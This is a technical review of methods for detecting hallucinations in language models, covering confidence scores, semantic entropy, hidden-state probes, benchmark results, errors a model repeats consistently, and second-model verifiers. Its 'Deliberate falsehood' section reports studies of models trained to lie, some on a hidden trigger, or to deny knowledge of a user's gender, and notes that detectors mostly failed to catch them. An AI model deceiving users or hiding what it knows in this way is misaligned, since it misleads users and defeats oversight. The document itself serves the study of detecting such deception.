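The simplest error score comes from asking the model to state its confidence as a number between 0 and 1, then subtracting that number from one. This works with any chatbot. P(True) uses the probability that the model labels the answer true. The version that Li and colleagues tested shows the model only the question and the answer, so it needs no labelled examples. If the vendor withholds token probabilities, P(True) gives only a true-or-false verdict, which cannot rank two answers that the model has labelled true.

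*HalluScan* (Cherif, 2026) compared six detectors on 600 answers from four small models with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters. Self-evaluation had the highest AUROC over all the answers, at 0.688, followed by agreement between five samples, at 0.638.

### Reading the hidden states

A probe is a small classifier that takes a model's hidden state as input. Probes are usually supervised. SAPLMA, for example, learns from answers someone has marked right or wrong, and it serves here only as a comparison. Label-free probes replace those marks with something a program can compute.

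Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic Entropy Probes*, replace them with semantic entropy. For each training question they store the hidden state from one greedy answer, sample ten more answers, and record whether the semantic entropy is high or low. They then fit a logistic regression:

P(high entropy) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·h + b)))

Here h is the hidden state, and training sets the weights w and the constant b. After training, the probe needs only one answer. It works almost as well on the last token of the question, before the model has written anything.

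The probe seems to track the model's uncertainty. When Kossen and colleagues gave Llama 2 7B a passage containing the answer, its accuracy rose from 26% to 78% and its mean semantic entropy fell from 1.84 to 0.50. The probe's predictions also fell, although it had been trained on questions without passages. On familiar question sets, it predicted errors about as well as a supervised probe. On unfamiliar ones, its AUROC was higher by 0.02 to 0.11, depending on the model. Sampling ten answers worked better than either probe. Because the probe is trained to predict semantic entropy, it probably also misses errors that a model repeats.

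MIND, from Su, Wang and colleagues' *Unsupervised Real-Time Hallucination Detection* (2024), generates its training labels from Wikipedia. The program cuts each article off just before a named entity and lets the model continue. It labels the continuation correct if it starts with the right entity, and a hallucination if the entity doesn't appear at all. A small neural network then learns to tell the two apart from the last token's hidden state. Some of these labels must be wrong, because "She was born in" can continue truthfully with either a town or a year.

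On sentences that people had checked, MIND beat the entailment version of SelfCheckGPT for all six models. Su and colleagues report an "AUC" without saying which curve it refers to, so the figures are hard to compare with other papers' AUROCs. They also found that a classifier trained on one model's text did much worse on another's, so it has to be retrained for every new model.

HaloScope uses a collection of true and false answers that haven't been labelled. It finds the directions in which the answers' hidden states vary most, estimates whether each answer is true from its position along those directions, and trains a classifier with these estimates as labels.

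Contrast-consistent search (CCS) trains its probe on pairs of opposite statements. If the probe's outputs for a pair are p₀ and p₁, training minimises

loss = min(p₀, p₁)² + (p₀ − (1 − p₁))²

averaged over all the pairs. The first term is small when the probe commits itself to one side, and the second when the two outputs add up to one. Outputs of 0.9 and 0.1 have a loss of 0.01, outputs of 0.5 and 0.5 have 0.25, and outputs of 0.9 and 0.8 have 1.13. The trouble is that the loss would be just as low for any other property that flips between a statement and its opposite. Kossen and colleagues note that other researchers have questioned whether such methods find truth at all.

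Chain-of-Embedding (2025) requires no training. It averages the hidden states at each layer and measures how the average changes in size and direction from one layer to the next, on the premise that these changes differ between right and wrong answers.

### Sixteen detectors on the same answers

Most of these methods come from papers that used different models, prompts and questions. Li and colleagues built OpenHalDet to compare detectors under the same conditions. Eight of its 17 datasets cover question answering, and the others cover answering from retrieved documents, summarisation, mathematics, science, programming, the use of software tools, and reading comprehension in several languages. Two Llama models (3.1 8B and 3.2 3B) and two Qwen3 models (8B and 14B) answered the questions, and 16 detectors, not including Chain-of-Embedding, scored the same answers.

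The detectors that need several samples all used the same five answers per question, drawn at a temperature of 1. GPT-4o-mini compared each answer with reference answers and labelled it as correct, a hallucination or an abstention. The researchers excluded the abstentions and set aside 20% of each dataset for testing.

The table gives the lowest and highest AUROC across the four models. SelfCheckGPT appears in two versions.

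| Detector | What it reads | Labels used to build it | Question answering | Summaries | All 17 datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | Model's own rating | None | 0.62–0.68 | 0.51–0.56 | 0.58–0.64 |
| P(True) | Probability of "true" | None | 0.68–0.77 | 0.59–0.64 | 0.67–0.72 |
| Perplexity | Token probabilities | None | 0.67–0.76 | 0.54–0.64 | 0.65–0.73 |
| Lexical similarity | Shared wording across samples | None | 0.60–0.71 | 0.52–0.61 | 0.61–0.69 |
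| SelfCheckGPT (BERTScore) | Similarity to samples | None | 0.60–0.73 | 0.54–0.62 | 0.59–0.72 |
| SelfCheckGPT (entailment) | Contradiction by samples | None | 0.63–0.74 | 0.59–0.70 | 0.62–0.70 |
| LN-Entropy | Probabilities of samples | None | 0.63–0.70 | 0.51–0.55 | 0.65–0.68 |
| SAR | The same, weighted by similarity | None | 0.61–0.70 | 0.51–0.56 | 0.63–0.68 |
| Semantic entropy | Meanings of samples | None | 0.59–0.66 | 0.52–0.56 | 0.58–0.62 |
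| EigenScore | Spread of samples' hidden states | None | 0.59–0.64 | 0.50–0.54 | 0.61–0.65 |
| CCS | Hidden states | To choose the direction | 0.54–0.62 | 0.51–0.55 | 0.57–0.60 |
| HaloScope | Hidden states | To choose settings | 0.57–0.61 | 0.52–0.54 | 0.58–0.61 |
| MIND | Hidden states | Yes | 0.75–0.78 | 0.59–0.67 | 0.74–0.76 |
| Semantic entropy probe | Hidden states | Yes | 0.65–0.81 | 0.53–0.65 | 0.62–0.78 |
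| SAPLMA | Hidden states | Yes | 0.74–0.81 | 0.57–0.67 | 0.73–0.78 |
| PRISM | Hidden states under a guiding prompt | Yes | 0.71–0.82 | 0.62–0.68 | 0.69–0.78 |
| ICR Probe | Hidden states and attention | Yes | 0.58–0.61 | 0.52–0.61 | 0.59–0.61 |

Like MIND, the semantic entropy probe was trained on labelled answers in this benchmark. The overview by Li and colleagues lists semantic entropy as its training signal, but their implementation notes describe fitting it to answers marked correct or hallucinated. These rows therefore show how well a probe on the hidden states can do when labels are available. Among the methods that need no labels, perplexity and P(True) do best on question answering, and neither needs repeated samples.

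The results in the rows marked "None" also depend on labels. Li and colleagues used the test labels to choose the direction of each score, so a detector with an AUROC of 0.45 would appear in the table with 0.55. A hospital without labels could not correct a reversed score this way. Cherif found that three of the six detectors in *HalluScan*, including semantic entropy, gave higher error scores to correct answers than to wrong ones. AUROC values between 0.50 and 0.55 in the table are best read as no evidence that a detector works.

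In the HaloScope row, the scores for the two Llama models match to two decimal places on nine of the 17 datasets, which is more likely to be a mistake in the results than a coincidence.

### Why semantic entropy scored higher in 2024

Semantic entropy scored 0.59 to 0.66 on question answering in this benchmark, below the mean of 0.790 that Farquhar and colleagues reported in 2024. Several differences in design could explain the gap.

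Part of the gap comes from the questions. Farquhar and colleagues withheld source passages and let the models answer freely, while Li and colleagues included multiple-choice questions and questions with passages. On TriviaQA, which both teams used, semantic entropy scored 0.71 to 0.79 in the newer benchmark, which removes much of the gap. On SVAMP, a set of arithmetic problems that both teams also used, it scored only 0.50 to 0.69. Li and colleagues asked for step-by-step solutions to these problems, and long solutions are harder to group by meaning.

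Results also vary by model. Semantic entropy did worse on both Qwen models than on either Llama model. Further training can make a model's answers more alike, as Liu found for Qwen3-14B.

Li and colleagues also changed the method, drawing five samples instead of ten and judging entailment with a RoBERTa model because the DeBERTa model they had intended to use would not run with their software. They weighted each sample by its likelihood and describe no correction for length. Without one, if every token has a probability of 0.8, a 5-token answer gets 28 times the weight of a 20-token answer, so the entropy can be close to zero even when the two answers disagree.

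Other detectors predicted errors better from the same five samples. In mathematics, lexical similarity, which compares wording, scored 0.69 to 0.82, while semantic entropy scored 0.51 to 0.62. This suggests that the grouping or the weighting caused semantic entropy's low scores, at least for long answers.

Villani and colleagues also found low scores on the five question sets from the 2024 study. Semantic entropy averaged 0.65 for Llama 3 8B and 0.59 for GPT-4o-mini, so the choice of questions cannot fully explain the low scores. The count-based version did better than the likelihood-weighted one in 15 of their 16 comparisons, although the two were about equal in the 2024 study. But Arana and colleagues measured 0.80 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, so recent models don't always score low. Neither 0.79 nor 0.62 is a safe figure to assume for a new system, and the count-based version is probably the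 better starting point for anyone using semantic entropy.

### Changes of task, model and language

A detector's score on one task is a poor predictor of its score on another. For Llama 3.1 8B, perplexity had an AUROC of 0.91 on TriviaQA and 0.60 on MBPP, a set of programming problems. The ranking of the detectors also depends on the model. On question answering, perplexity beat P(True) for both Llama models but did worse than P(True) for both Qwen models. Li and colleagues also tested the larger Llama 3.3 70B on seven of the datasets, where semantic entropy scored 0.57 to 0.73 and perplexity 0.62 to 0.81.

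Some of this variation is chance. HumanEval, another programming set, had only 33 test answers for Llama 3.2 3B, and the 95% confidence interval for perplexity's score runs from 0.30 to 0.77. P(True)'s score of 0.97 for Qwen3-8B on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining documents, may also come from a small test. Every detector's score there is a multiple of 1/64 or halfway between two, as would happen with only eight right and eight wrong answers, which form 64 pairs.

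The detectors usually do worst on summarisation. When Li and colleagues average the detectors' scores at each of the three levels of access, summarisation has the lowest average in nine of the twelve combinations of model and access level. One likely reason is that a document has many good summaries, so a model can be unsure which facts to mention without being wrong about any of them. That uncertainty lowers token probabilities and increases disagreement between samples. The test used one-sentence summaries of news articles, so the figures may not carry over to discharge summaries, but they give little reason to rely on these detectors there. The detectors did somewhat better on answers drawn from retrieved documents, where perplexity scored 0.62 to 0.74.

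Switching from English to another language can reduce a detector's performance much less than it reduces the model's accuracy. Datta, Chilukuri and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?*, tested four models in English, German, Hindi, Bengali and Urdu. On questions about capitals, average accuracy was 64% lower in Bengali than in English, but the AUROC of a supervised probe was only 6% lower. The drop in AUROC was larger on science questions from university-style exams, at 18%. Datta and colleagues trained these probes on labelled answers in the test language. When they trained a similar probe on English alone, its AUROC on the capitals questions was 30% lower in Bengali and 35% lower in Urdu.

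The models answered 77% of the English capitals questions correctly and about 28% of the Bengali ones, so a detector with the same AUROC in both languages would still leave far more errors among the released Bengali answers.

### Errors in the test labels

All of these comparisons treat the test labels as the truth. Li and colleagues describe theirs as scalable labels, not human-certified judgements. GPT-4o-mini assigns them, marking an answer correct if it agrees with a reference, and a hallucination if it matches a known wrong answer or contains invented facts. A faithful summary that covers different facts from those in the reference fits neither rule, which may be another reason why summarisation scores are low. GPT-4o-mini labels the programming answers in the same way, although running the code would be a better test.

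Datta and colleagues labelled answers with a program that marks an answer correct if it contains the reference answer. Checks by hand agreed with the program's labels in more than 95% of cases in English and more than 88% in the other languages.

Error rates of this size matter. Suppose a share a of the answers labelled wrong are really right, and a share b of those labelled right are really wrong. If these mistakes have nothing to do with the detector's scores, then

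measured AUROC = 0.5 + (true AUROC − 0.5) × (1 − a − b)

With a and b both at 12%, a true AUROC of 0.80 would be measured as 0.73. Differences in labelling could therefore explain a good part of the gaps between the AUROCs that papers report.

Grading mistakes that depend on an answer's features can make a detector look better or worse than it is. Kossen and colleagues graded short answers by how many words each shared with the reference answer. That method penalises a correct answer for being wordy, so a detector that merely responds to length would get credit for finding an "error".

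Human labels have their own bias. To test MIND, Su and colleagues kept only the sentences on which two annotators agreed. This makes the labels more reliable but also removes doubtful cases, which a detector in a hospital would still have to score.

### What each method costs

Li and colleagues timed the detectors on up to 100 questions per dataset, using Llama 3.2 3B and one data-centre GPU. The times are averages over four datasets.

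| Detector | Extra tokens per question | Seconds per 100 questions |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0 | 4.5 |
| Stated confidence | 3 | 11 |
| P(True) | 68 | 174 |
| Semantic entropy | 224 | 444 |
| SelfCheckGPT (entailment) | 224 | 441 |

Generating the samples takes almost all of the time for the last two. The absolute times depend on the hardware, and at least one is doubtful. SAR needs the same five samples but is listed at only 5 seconds, which probably leaves out the time to generate them.

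A trained probe adds very little time when checking an answer. For Llama 2 7B, MIND took 0.05 seconds to check an answer that took 1.52 seconds to write, while the versions of SelfCheckGPT took 10 to 18 times as long as writing the answer. Most of the work is in preparing and training the probe. A semantic entropy probe needs ten samples for every training question, and Su and colleagues found that MIND improved until it had about 4,000 training examples. An organisation would have to repeat this work whenever it changed models.

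Some methods also reduce the computation that sampling requires. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) estimates semantic entropy with a Bayesian method that needs 41% fewer samples, on average, for the same performance. Cherif used each question's features to choose between detectors that need more or less computation, which cut total computation by a factor of about 1.7 with little loss of quality.

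Perplexity is the obvious baseline for a service with access to token probabilities. A method that uses a hundred times as much compute should have to beat perplexity on the service's own questions.

### What the vendor has to provide

What the vendor returns decides which of these methods a hospital or law firm can run.

| What the user can get | Methods this makes possible |
|---|---|
| Text only | Stated confidence, SelfCheckGPT, count-based semantic entropy |
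| Probabilities of the chosen tokens | Also perplexity, P(True), likelihood-weighted semantic entropy |
| Probabilities of the alternatives | Also token entropy, calibrated entropy score |
| The whole model | Also semantic entropy probes, MIND, HaloScope, CCS, Chain-of-Embedding |

Access to token probabilities varies by vendor and can vary between models from the same vendor. Villani and colleagues obtained them for GPT-4.1, its mini and nano versions, and GPT-4o-mini, but note that some providers don't supply them. The successors to those four models may not supply them either. The buyer should check the documentation for the exact model and version, and check it again after an upgrade, because a perplexity-based detector would stop working if the vendor stopped returning probabilities. If the service returns probabilities for only the few most likely tokens, the program has to calculate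 entropy from an incomplete distribution.

Sampling methods depend on the temperature setting. If the vendor fixes it, repeating a question may still produce different answers, but the user can't make them vary more, and results published for a temperature of 1 may not apply.

If a model reasons before it answers and the vendor hides the reasoning, users can compute perplexity only on the final answer. The model has usually reached a conclusion by then, so the last few tokens may all be highly probable even if the reasoning switched between two drugs. Asking the question several times would still reveal this uncertainty, but users would pay for the reasoning each time.

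The results for label-free probes are not strong enough to justify hosting an open model just to read its hidden states, but an organisation that already hosts its model, perhaps for confidentiality, can try the probes at little extra cost.

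## Errors a model repeats consistently, and why they escape detection

A model can give the same wrong answer every time someone asks the question. Tan and colleagues define an error as self-consistent when fifteen extra answers sampled from the model all match its wrong main answer. A user is unlikely to catch such an error by asking again, because the repetition looks like confirmation. Sebastian Farquhar, who helped develop semantic entropy, says in the University of Oxford's *Major research into ‘hallucinating’ generative models advances reliability of artificial intelligence* that AI is most dangerous when it fails confidently and systematically.

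### How common they are

Tan and colleagues counted inconsistent and self-consistent errors in nine Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. The questions came from TriviaQA and the science question set SciQ. As the models got larger, inconsistent errors became much rarer, while self-consistent errors stayed about as common or became slightly more common.

Self-consistent errors therefore make up a growing share of what larger models get wrong, which lowers the AUROC of any detector that relies on disagreement. A detector's overall AUROC is the average of its AUROCs on inconsistent and self-consistent errors, weighted by the number of each. Suppose a detector scores 0.88 on inconsistent errors and 0.46 on self-consistent ones, and a small model makes 40 inconsistent and 10 self-consistent errors per hundred questions. The overall AUROC is 0.80. If a larger model makes 10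 of each, it falls to 0.67, even though the model makes fewer errors and the detector's score on each kind is unchanged. All nine models date from 2024, so it is unclear whether the trend continues in current ones.

The share of errors that a model repeats consistently also depends on the subject. Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi (2026), in *Rethinking Hallucinations*, gave 16 models the same multiple-choice questions in several formats, for example with the options in a different order. On Med-HALT, a set of medical questions, each model's accuracy hardly changed between formats, but its answer changed on more than half of the questions. Ganesh and colleagues call an answer consistent if two randomly chosen formats both produce it at least 80% of the time, which allows about one format in ten to differ. By this looser standard, most errors on Med-HALT were still inconsistent, while most errors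 on TruthfulQA, which asks about common misconceptions, were consistent.

One Med-HALT question describes a woman who is 28 weeks pregnant, has a fever and joint pain, and is awaiting a test for Lyme disease. Llama 3 8B chose different drugs depending on the order of the options. The version with further training chose tetracycline every time, although the drug has known risks in pregnancy. A detector that relies on disagreement among a model's answers could flag the first model's answer but not the second's.

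The models' accuracy on Med-HALT was only 25–30%, so they were probably guessing on many questions. A more capable model would guess less, so these results do not show that medical errors are usually inconsistent.

### How much each detector loses

Tan and colleagues built two test sets to compare detectors, one with only self-consistent errors and one with only inconsistent errors. The sets had equal numbers of wrong answers, and the same number of right answers for comparison. The table gives AUROCs for Llama 3.1 8B on SciQ, and the range over four models and both question sets.

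| Detector | Llama on SciQ: inconsistent errors | Llama on SciQ: self-consistent errors | Range: inconsistent errors | Range: self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average token probability | 0.82 | 0.63 | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |
| P(True) | 0.76 | 0.63 | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.88 | 0.46 | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Supervised probe, trained on the other question set | 0.91 | 0.73 | 0.86–0.92 | 0.69–0.79 |
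| Supervised probe, trained on the same question set | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.86–0.96 | 0.75–0.86 |

Much of the fall in semantic entropy's AUROC follows from how self-consistent errors are defined. Semantic entropy measures disagreement among samples, and the researchers selected these errors because the samples agreed. If every self-consistent error scores zero, no wrong answer can score higher than a right one, so the AUROC can't exceed 0.5, which it reaches only when every right answer also scores zero. An AUROC of 0.46 would then mean that 92% of the right answers scored zero and the other 8% were ranked as riskier than every wrong answer.

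The other rows are more informative because those methods don't compare samples. Average token probability still has a related weakness, since the model usually gives a high probability to an answer that appears in all fifteen samples. P(True) was usually the best label-free method on self-consistent errors, scoring 0.68 to 0.75 on trivia but only 0.53 to 0.66 on science.

The supervised probes generally did better than the label-free methods, so the hidden states contain some information about self-consistent errors. The one exception was Mistral 12B on trivia, where P(True) scored 0.75 and the probe trained on science questions 0.69. But the probes learned from labelled examples of this kind of error, which few organisations would have, and they still detected these errors less well than inconsistent ones. Tan and colleagues conclude that one model's internal states may not be enough. They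 add a second model, partly because different models seldom share these errors (the overlap was 9.6% for one pair).

Semantic entropy also performs poorly on misconceptions when the errors were not selected for agreement across samples. *The Confidence Manifold (2026)* tested it on TruthfulQA with five samples per question and found an AUROC of 0.58, against 0.77 to 0.92 for probes. Average entropy was slightly higher for wrong answers (0.115) than for right ones (0.060), but the difference was too small to separate the two groups well.

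A test can hide this weakness if it counts openly uncertain answers as errors. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) re-evaluated 14 methods for detecting or reducing hallucinations and found that the detectors flagged answers such as "I am not sure but maybe ..." more often than confident errors. A detector gets credit for flagging such an answer even though the user could already see the doubt. Of 24 researchers who had published on hallucination and answered Kim and colleagues' survey, 23 said that papers should separate confident errors from expressed uncertainty, but only four said that their own work had done so.

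If a model is trained to reliably answer "I don't know" when it lacks the answer, its refusals have low entropy. *Epistemic Observability in Language Models (2026)* notes that entropy cannot distinguish these refusals from confident correct answers. It also reports that the entropy signal reverses on questions that ask for citations, so a program has to look the citations up.

### Errors that a new wording corrects

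Rewording a question removes some errors that a model repeats when the wording stays the same. Kim and colleagues tested this with 30 paraphrases of each question, several versions of the instructions and five sampling settings. If any combination produced the right answer, they classed the error as a "semantic illusion". If none did, and the model never expressed uncertainty, they called it a "confabulation", a word Farquhar and colleagues use in nearly the opposite sense.

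This classification divides errors differently from the one by Tan and colleagues. A model may give the same wrong answer in all fifteen samples but the right one when the question is reworded. It may also give a different wrong answer to each wording. Kim and colleagues would call that error a confabulation, even though the disagreement between answers makes it easy to detect.

A few paraphrases may not be enough to produce the right answer. Among errors that at least one paraphrase corrected, the median share of paraphrases that produced the right answer was 17% for the Gemma model and 13% for the Llama model. At 17%, five paraphrases would all fail to produce it 39% of the time, and ten would all fail 16% of the time. Kim and colleagues recommend about ten, because their classifications changed little after that.

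Rewording a question is less useful when no version of it produces the right answer. Kim and colleagues found that signals from inside the model were more informative about these errors than those from its output. These errors were also the hardest to correct, even when the researchers supplied outside knowledge.

### False claims that follow one another in long answers

Errors can also become stable in long answers, because the model bases each sentence on the ones before it. If a biography has already placed someone in the wrong city, the model may go on to name a university there, a false claim that fits the text so far.

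Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, measured how often one unsupported claim follows another. Models from the Qwen3, OLMo 3 and Llama 3 families wrote long factual answers, and Claude searched the web to label each claim as supported or unsupported. In answers that contained both kinds of claim, Qwen3-8B's next claim was unsupported 29% of the time after a supported claim and 50% of the time after an unsupported one. For Qwen3-0.6B, the figures were 74% and 80%. Part of this pattern may arise because neighbouring claims are often about the same obscure detail.

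The model's uncertainty rises at the first false claim but soon falls again. In Qwen3-8B, token entropy averaged 0.57 nats just before the claim, reached 1.39 at its first token, and then settled at 0.63. Across four Qwen3 models, half of the rise disappeared in less than one token. A detector that relies on entropy spikes therefore has only a brief chance to catch the first false claim, and may find no new spike at the claims that follow. But entropy doesn't fully return to its earlier level. In Qwen3-0.6B it settled at 1.46, well above the 1.01 before the error.

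Chakrabarti contrasts this entropy with a measure of "risk", which depends on a stronger reference model. For each possible next token, the program calculates

δ = log P(token | model) − log P(token | reference model)

The average of δ, weighted by the model's own probabilities, measures how far the model and the reference differ overall. The variance of δ is the measure of risk. Suppose the model gives "1998" a probability of 0.9 and "1999" a probability of 0.1, while the reference gives each 0.5. The values of δ, the natural log of the model's probability divided by the reference's, are 0.59 and −1.61, and their variance is 0.43. If the reference also gave 0.9 and 0.1, both values and the variance would be zero. The model's own entropy is 0.33 in both cases, so it does not show whether the reference differs from the model.

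After a false claim, the standard deviation of δ took 3.4 to 4.6 tokens to lose half of its rise, which is longer than entropy took but still only a few words. These measurements used Qwen3-14B as the reference, and a second test with DeepSeek-V3 gave the same broad contrast. An organisation that already uses the strongest model available would have no stronger reference to compare it with.

Chakrabarti then calculated semantic entropy for the unsupported claims made by four Qwen3 models, separating those that began a run of false claims from those that followed.

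| Model | First false claims | Following false claims | Semantic entropy, first | Semantic entropy, following |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 763 | 4,588 | 0.365 | 0.264 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 737 | 2,754 | 0.296 | 0.204 |
| Qwen3-4B | 708 | 2,110 | 0.306 | 0.203 |
| Qwen3-8B | 650 | 1,448 | 0.255 | 0.167 |

Semantic entropy was 28–34% lower on the claims that followed, which were nearly four times as numerous (10,900 against 2,858). The smallest model raises that ratio considerably, as it falls from 6.0 for Qwen3-0.6B to 2.2 for Qwen3-8B.

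A minor invented detail could score low simply because the other answers left it out, so the low scores may not mean that the model was confident. The program compared each claim with 25 other complete answers, recorded whether each answer supported it, contradicted it or did neither, and calculated the entropy over these three outcomes. If 24 answers never mentioned the claim and one contradicted it, the score would be 0.17, about the average for following claims in Qwen3-8B. In their method for long text, Farquhar and colleagues ask direct questions about each claim, which would reduce this problem, but Chakrabarti did not test that method. The comparison also omits true claims, so it does not give an AUROC.

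An intervention provides some evidence that the risk itself causes later errors. When the two models differed sharply, a program reduced the variance of δ while keeping its average fixed. The share of unsupported claims in the rest of the answer fell by 35–74% in six models, and in Qwen3-8B it fell from 35% to 13%. Chakrabarti calls this an upper limit for such a method, because the program consults the stronger model throughout and the results use the best setting for each model.

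In a second experiment, Chakrabarti intervened only between two consecutive false claims, and 21–60% of the second claims became true. This result is harder to interpret. Chakrabarti selected cases in which the second claim was false, so some would have become true on any new attempt. The experiment had no comparison group in which the model wrote the second claim again without the intervention.

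The paper also shows that the larger of two models deteriorated more, in relative terms, over the course of an answer, though this is a narrower finding than its claim that larger models are less reliable. The share of unsupported claims rose by 153% for Qwen3-32B, from 11% at the start to roughly 28% at the end, and by 14% for Qwen3-0.6B, from about 63% to roughly 72%. The larger model was therefore still much more accurate at the end. Someone who reviews long answers from a good model should still check the later parts at least as carefully as the opening, because the error rate can rise sharply.

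### Why correct examples alone are not enough

If a model's own signals don't reveal an error, a program might still learn to recognise errors from many correct statements. *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* examines this idea as a mathematical game.

The game starts with a numbered list of possible worlds, each a set of true statements. One of them, K, is the real world, but the detector is not told which. G is the set of statements that the language model can produce, and the model errs if G contains anything outside K. The detector receives true statements from K one at a time, and every statement in K eventually appears. It can also check whether any given statement belongs to G or to a particular possible world. After each statement it receives, it guesses whether the model errs, and it succeeds if all its guesses are right from some point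 on.

The main theorem is that a successful detector exists exactly when a program could work out which world is real from the same examples. Mathematicians call this task language identification in the limit, and have known for decades that it is impossible for many collections of languages.

In the straightforward half of the proof, a program that has identified the real world checks the model's statements against it one by one. In the other half, the program treats each possible world in turn as if it were the language model. The examples eventually rule out every world that lacks a true statement, and the detector eventually rules out every world that contains a false one, which leaves only the real world.

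A simple collection shows why detection can fail. Let the possible worlds be {1}, {1, 2}, {1, 2, 3} and so on, together with the set of all positive whole numbers. Suppose the model can output any positive whole number, so that it errs in every world except the last. An opponent can defeat any detector as follows:

1. The opponent presents 1, 1, 1, … If this went on forever, the real world would be {1} and the model would err, so a successful detector must eventually guess "errs".
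2. The opponent then switches to 2, 2, 2, … The examples now fit {1, 2}, where the model also errs, so the detector must guess "errs" again.
3. The opponent does the same with 3, 4 and every later number.

The complete list contains every positive whole number, so the real world is the last one, where the model never errs. But the detector outputs "errs" infinitely many times, so it never settles on the right answer.

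Dana Angluin found the general condition for identification in 1980. Each world must contain a finite set of statements, called a tell-tale, that no smaller world in the collection also contains in full. The set of all positive whole numbers has no tell-tale when the collection also includes every set {1, …, m}, because any finite set of positive whole numbers fits inside {1, …, m} if m is its largest member.

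Other collections do meet the condition, so detection from correct examples is possible for them. For example, if the worlds are the multiples of 1, the multiples of 2, the multiples of 3 and so on, the greatest common divisor of the examples eventually identifies the right one.

Labelled errors remove the difficulty. Suppose the detector receives every possible statement, each marked true or false, and answers "errs" once it receives a statement marked false that the model can produce. If the real world is {1, …, n}, the number n + 1 eventually arrives marked false, and the detector is right from then on. If the real world contains every number, no such statement arrives, so the detector never answers "errs". The paper's second theorem shows that this works for every countable collection.

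These theorems concern whether a model ever errs, not whether a particular answer is wrong. A model that makes one false statement in a billion counts as a failure, as does one that is usually wrong. "Eventually" also has no time limit, so even the positive result doesn't establish how many labelled errors are needed. The detector in the game has no token probabilities, reference documents or second model, all of which a practical error score can use. The paper leaves open whether it would be easier to detect only that the share of errors exceeds some threshold.

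### Deliberate falsehood

A model may also state a falsehood when it could have given the right answer, because its instructions or training favour the falsehood. The falsehood may vary between samples, as when a model told to name a false capital of France chooses a different city each time. But a model trained to deny a particular fact would probably repeat the same denial, and sampling methods would then miss it.

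Asking the model separately whether its answer is true sometimes exposes a falsehood. In *Confidently Deceptive*, Asad, Obadinma and colleagues (2026) had models rate how likely each answer was to be correct and how firmly they could defend it. The tests placed the models under conflicting pressures without telling them to say anything false. Another model compared the reasoning and the answer with the known facts and flagged deceptive responses.

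On two benchmarks, low correctness ratings identified the responses flagged as deceptive with AUROCs of 0.88 and 0.86 for Qwen3-32B, and 0.72 and 0.83 for GLM-4.7-Flash. Willingness to defend the answer was a weaker signal for Qwen (0.73 and 0.72), and token probabilities were weaker than the correctness rating for both models. These AUROCs are not directly comparable with those for error detection, because they measure how well the rating separates deceptive responses from all others, which may include ordinary mistakes.

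The signal disappeared in some models that researchers had trained to answer falsely. These models answered yes-or-no questions correctly unless the prompt contained an irrelevant trigger, such as a woman's name, which made them give the opposite answer. Qwen2.5-72B rated its false answers as 87% likely to be correct, on average. Ratings of correctness, willingness to defend the answer and token probabilities all had AUROCs between 0.45 and 0.56, where 0.5 is chance. Asad and colleagues note that the model behaves as though it believes the false answer, so this may be closer to a misconception learned in training than to a lie.

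In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) tried to remove that ambiguity by training 13 versions of two Qwen models to hide something in their answers while stating it in their written reasoning. One version treats the user as a woman, using feminine forms when it translates her sentences into French. When asked directly, it denies knowing the user's gender, although it writes in its reasoning that it knows and should deny knowing.

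Cooney and colleagues tested three detectors that use token probabilities or internal activations, all trained on labelled examples of lies. They measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers correctly identified as honest. Guessing scores 0.5. When a prompt told the original models to lie, the detectors had median scores of 0.81 to 0.85. On the models trained to lie, they scored 0.50, 0.52 and 0.65.

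A fourth detector, a language model that read the written reasoning, scored 0.82 on the trained models. Cooney and colleagues caution that this figure is partly due to their design, because they had used the reasoning to confirm what each model "believed". The method also requires access to the reasoning, which some vendors hide, and it would fail if the reasoning contained no mention of the lie.

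## Using a second model to check the first

If a model makes the same error every time, asking it again won't expose the error, but a different model may answer correctly. Developers use different training data and methods, so an error that one model picked up in training may be absent from another. Tan and colleagues looked at the questions on which Qwen2.5 14B gave the same wrong answer in every sample. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of them.

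That figure probably overstates how useful a second model is. Llama 3.1 70B is five times the size of the model it was compared with, and an error counted as shared only if Llama also repeated it in every sample. If Llama gave the same wrong answer in all but one of its samples, the error would not count as shared, even though checking against a single answer from Llama would usually miss it.

Researchers call the second model a verifier. The check can use the verifier's hidden states, its token probabilities, its own answer or its assessment of the first model's answer.

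### The verifier's hidden states

Tan and colleagues built a cross-model probe. The first model answers a question, and a program passes the question and answer to the verifier and records the verifier's hidden state. One probe estimates the chance of error from the first model's hidden state and another does so from the verifier's. The program then combines them:

score = (1 − λ) × first model's probe + λ × verifier's probe

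The method is supervised because both probes learn from answers marked right or wrong, and the researchers chose λ, a weight between 0 and 1, by testing values on additional labelled answers.

The verifier raised the AUROC on self-consistent errors by 0.01 to 0.08 when the probes were trained on the same question set, and by 0.05 to 0.10 when they were trained on a different one. Tan and colleagues also compared four verifiers on Qwen2.5 7B's answers to science questions, where the model's own probe scored 0.825.

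| Verifier | Best λ | Verifier's probe alone | Both probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.25 | 0.813 | 0.836 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.50 | 0.813 | 0.845 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 1.00 | 0.869 | 0.869 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.85 | 0.874 | 0.879 |

A verifier from another model family added about 0.01, and a much larger one added about 0.03. With the two largest verifiers, the first model's own hidden states added almost nothing.

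### The verifier's token probabilities

Gorbett and Jana avoid labels by measuring how improbable the verifier finds the first model's words. Cross-model perplexity uses the ordinary formula for perplexity, but takes the probabilities from the verifier:

cross-model perplexity = exp(−(1/n) Σ log P_verifier(token | question, earlier tokens))

The verifier writes nothing. Because the answer already exists, the network can compute the probabilities of all n tokens in one pass.

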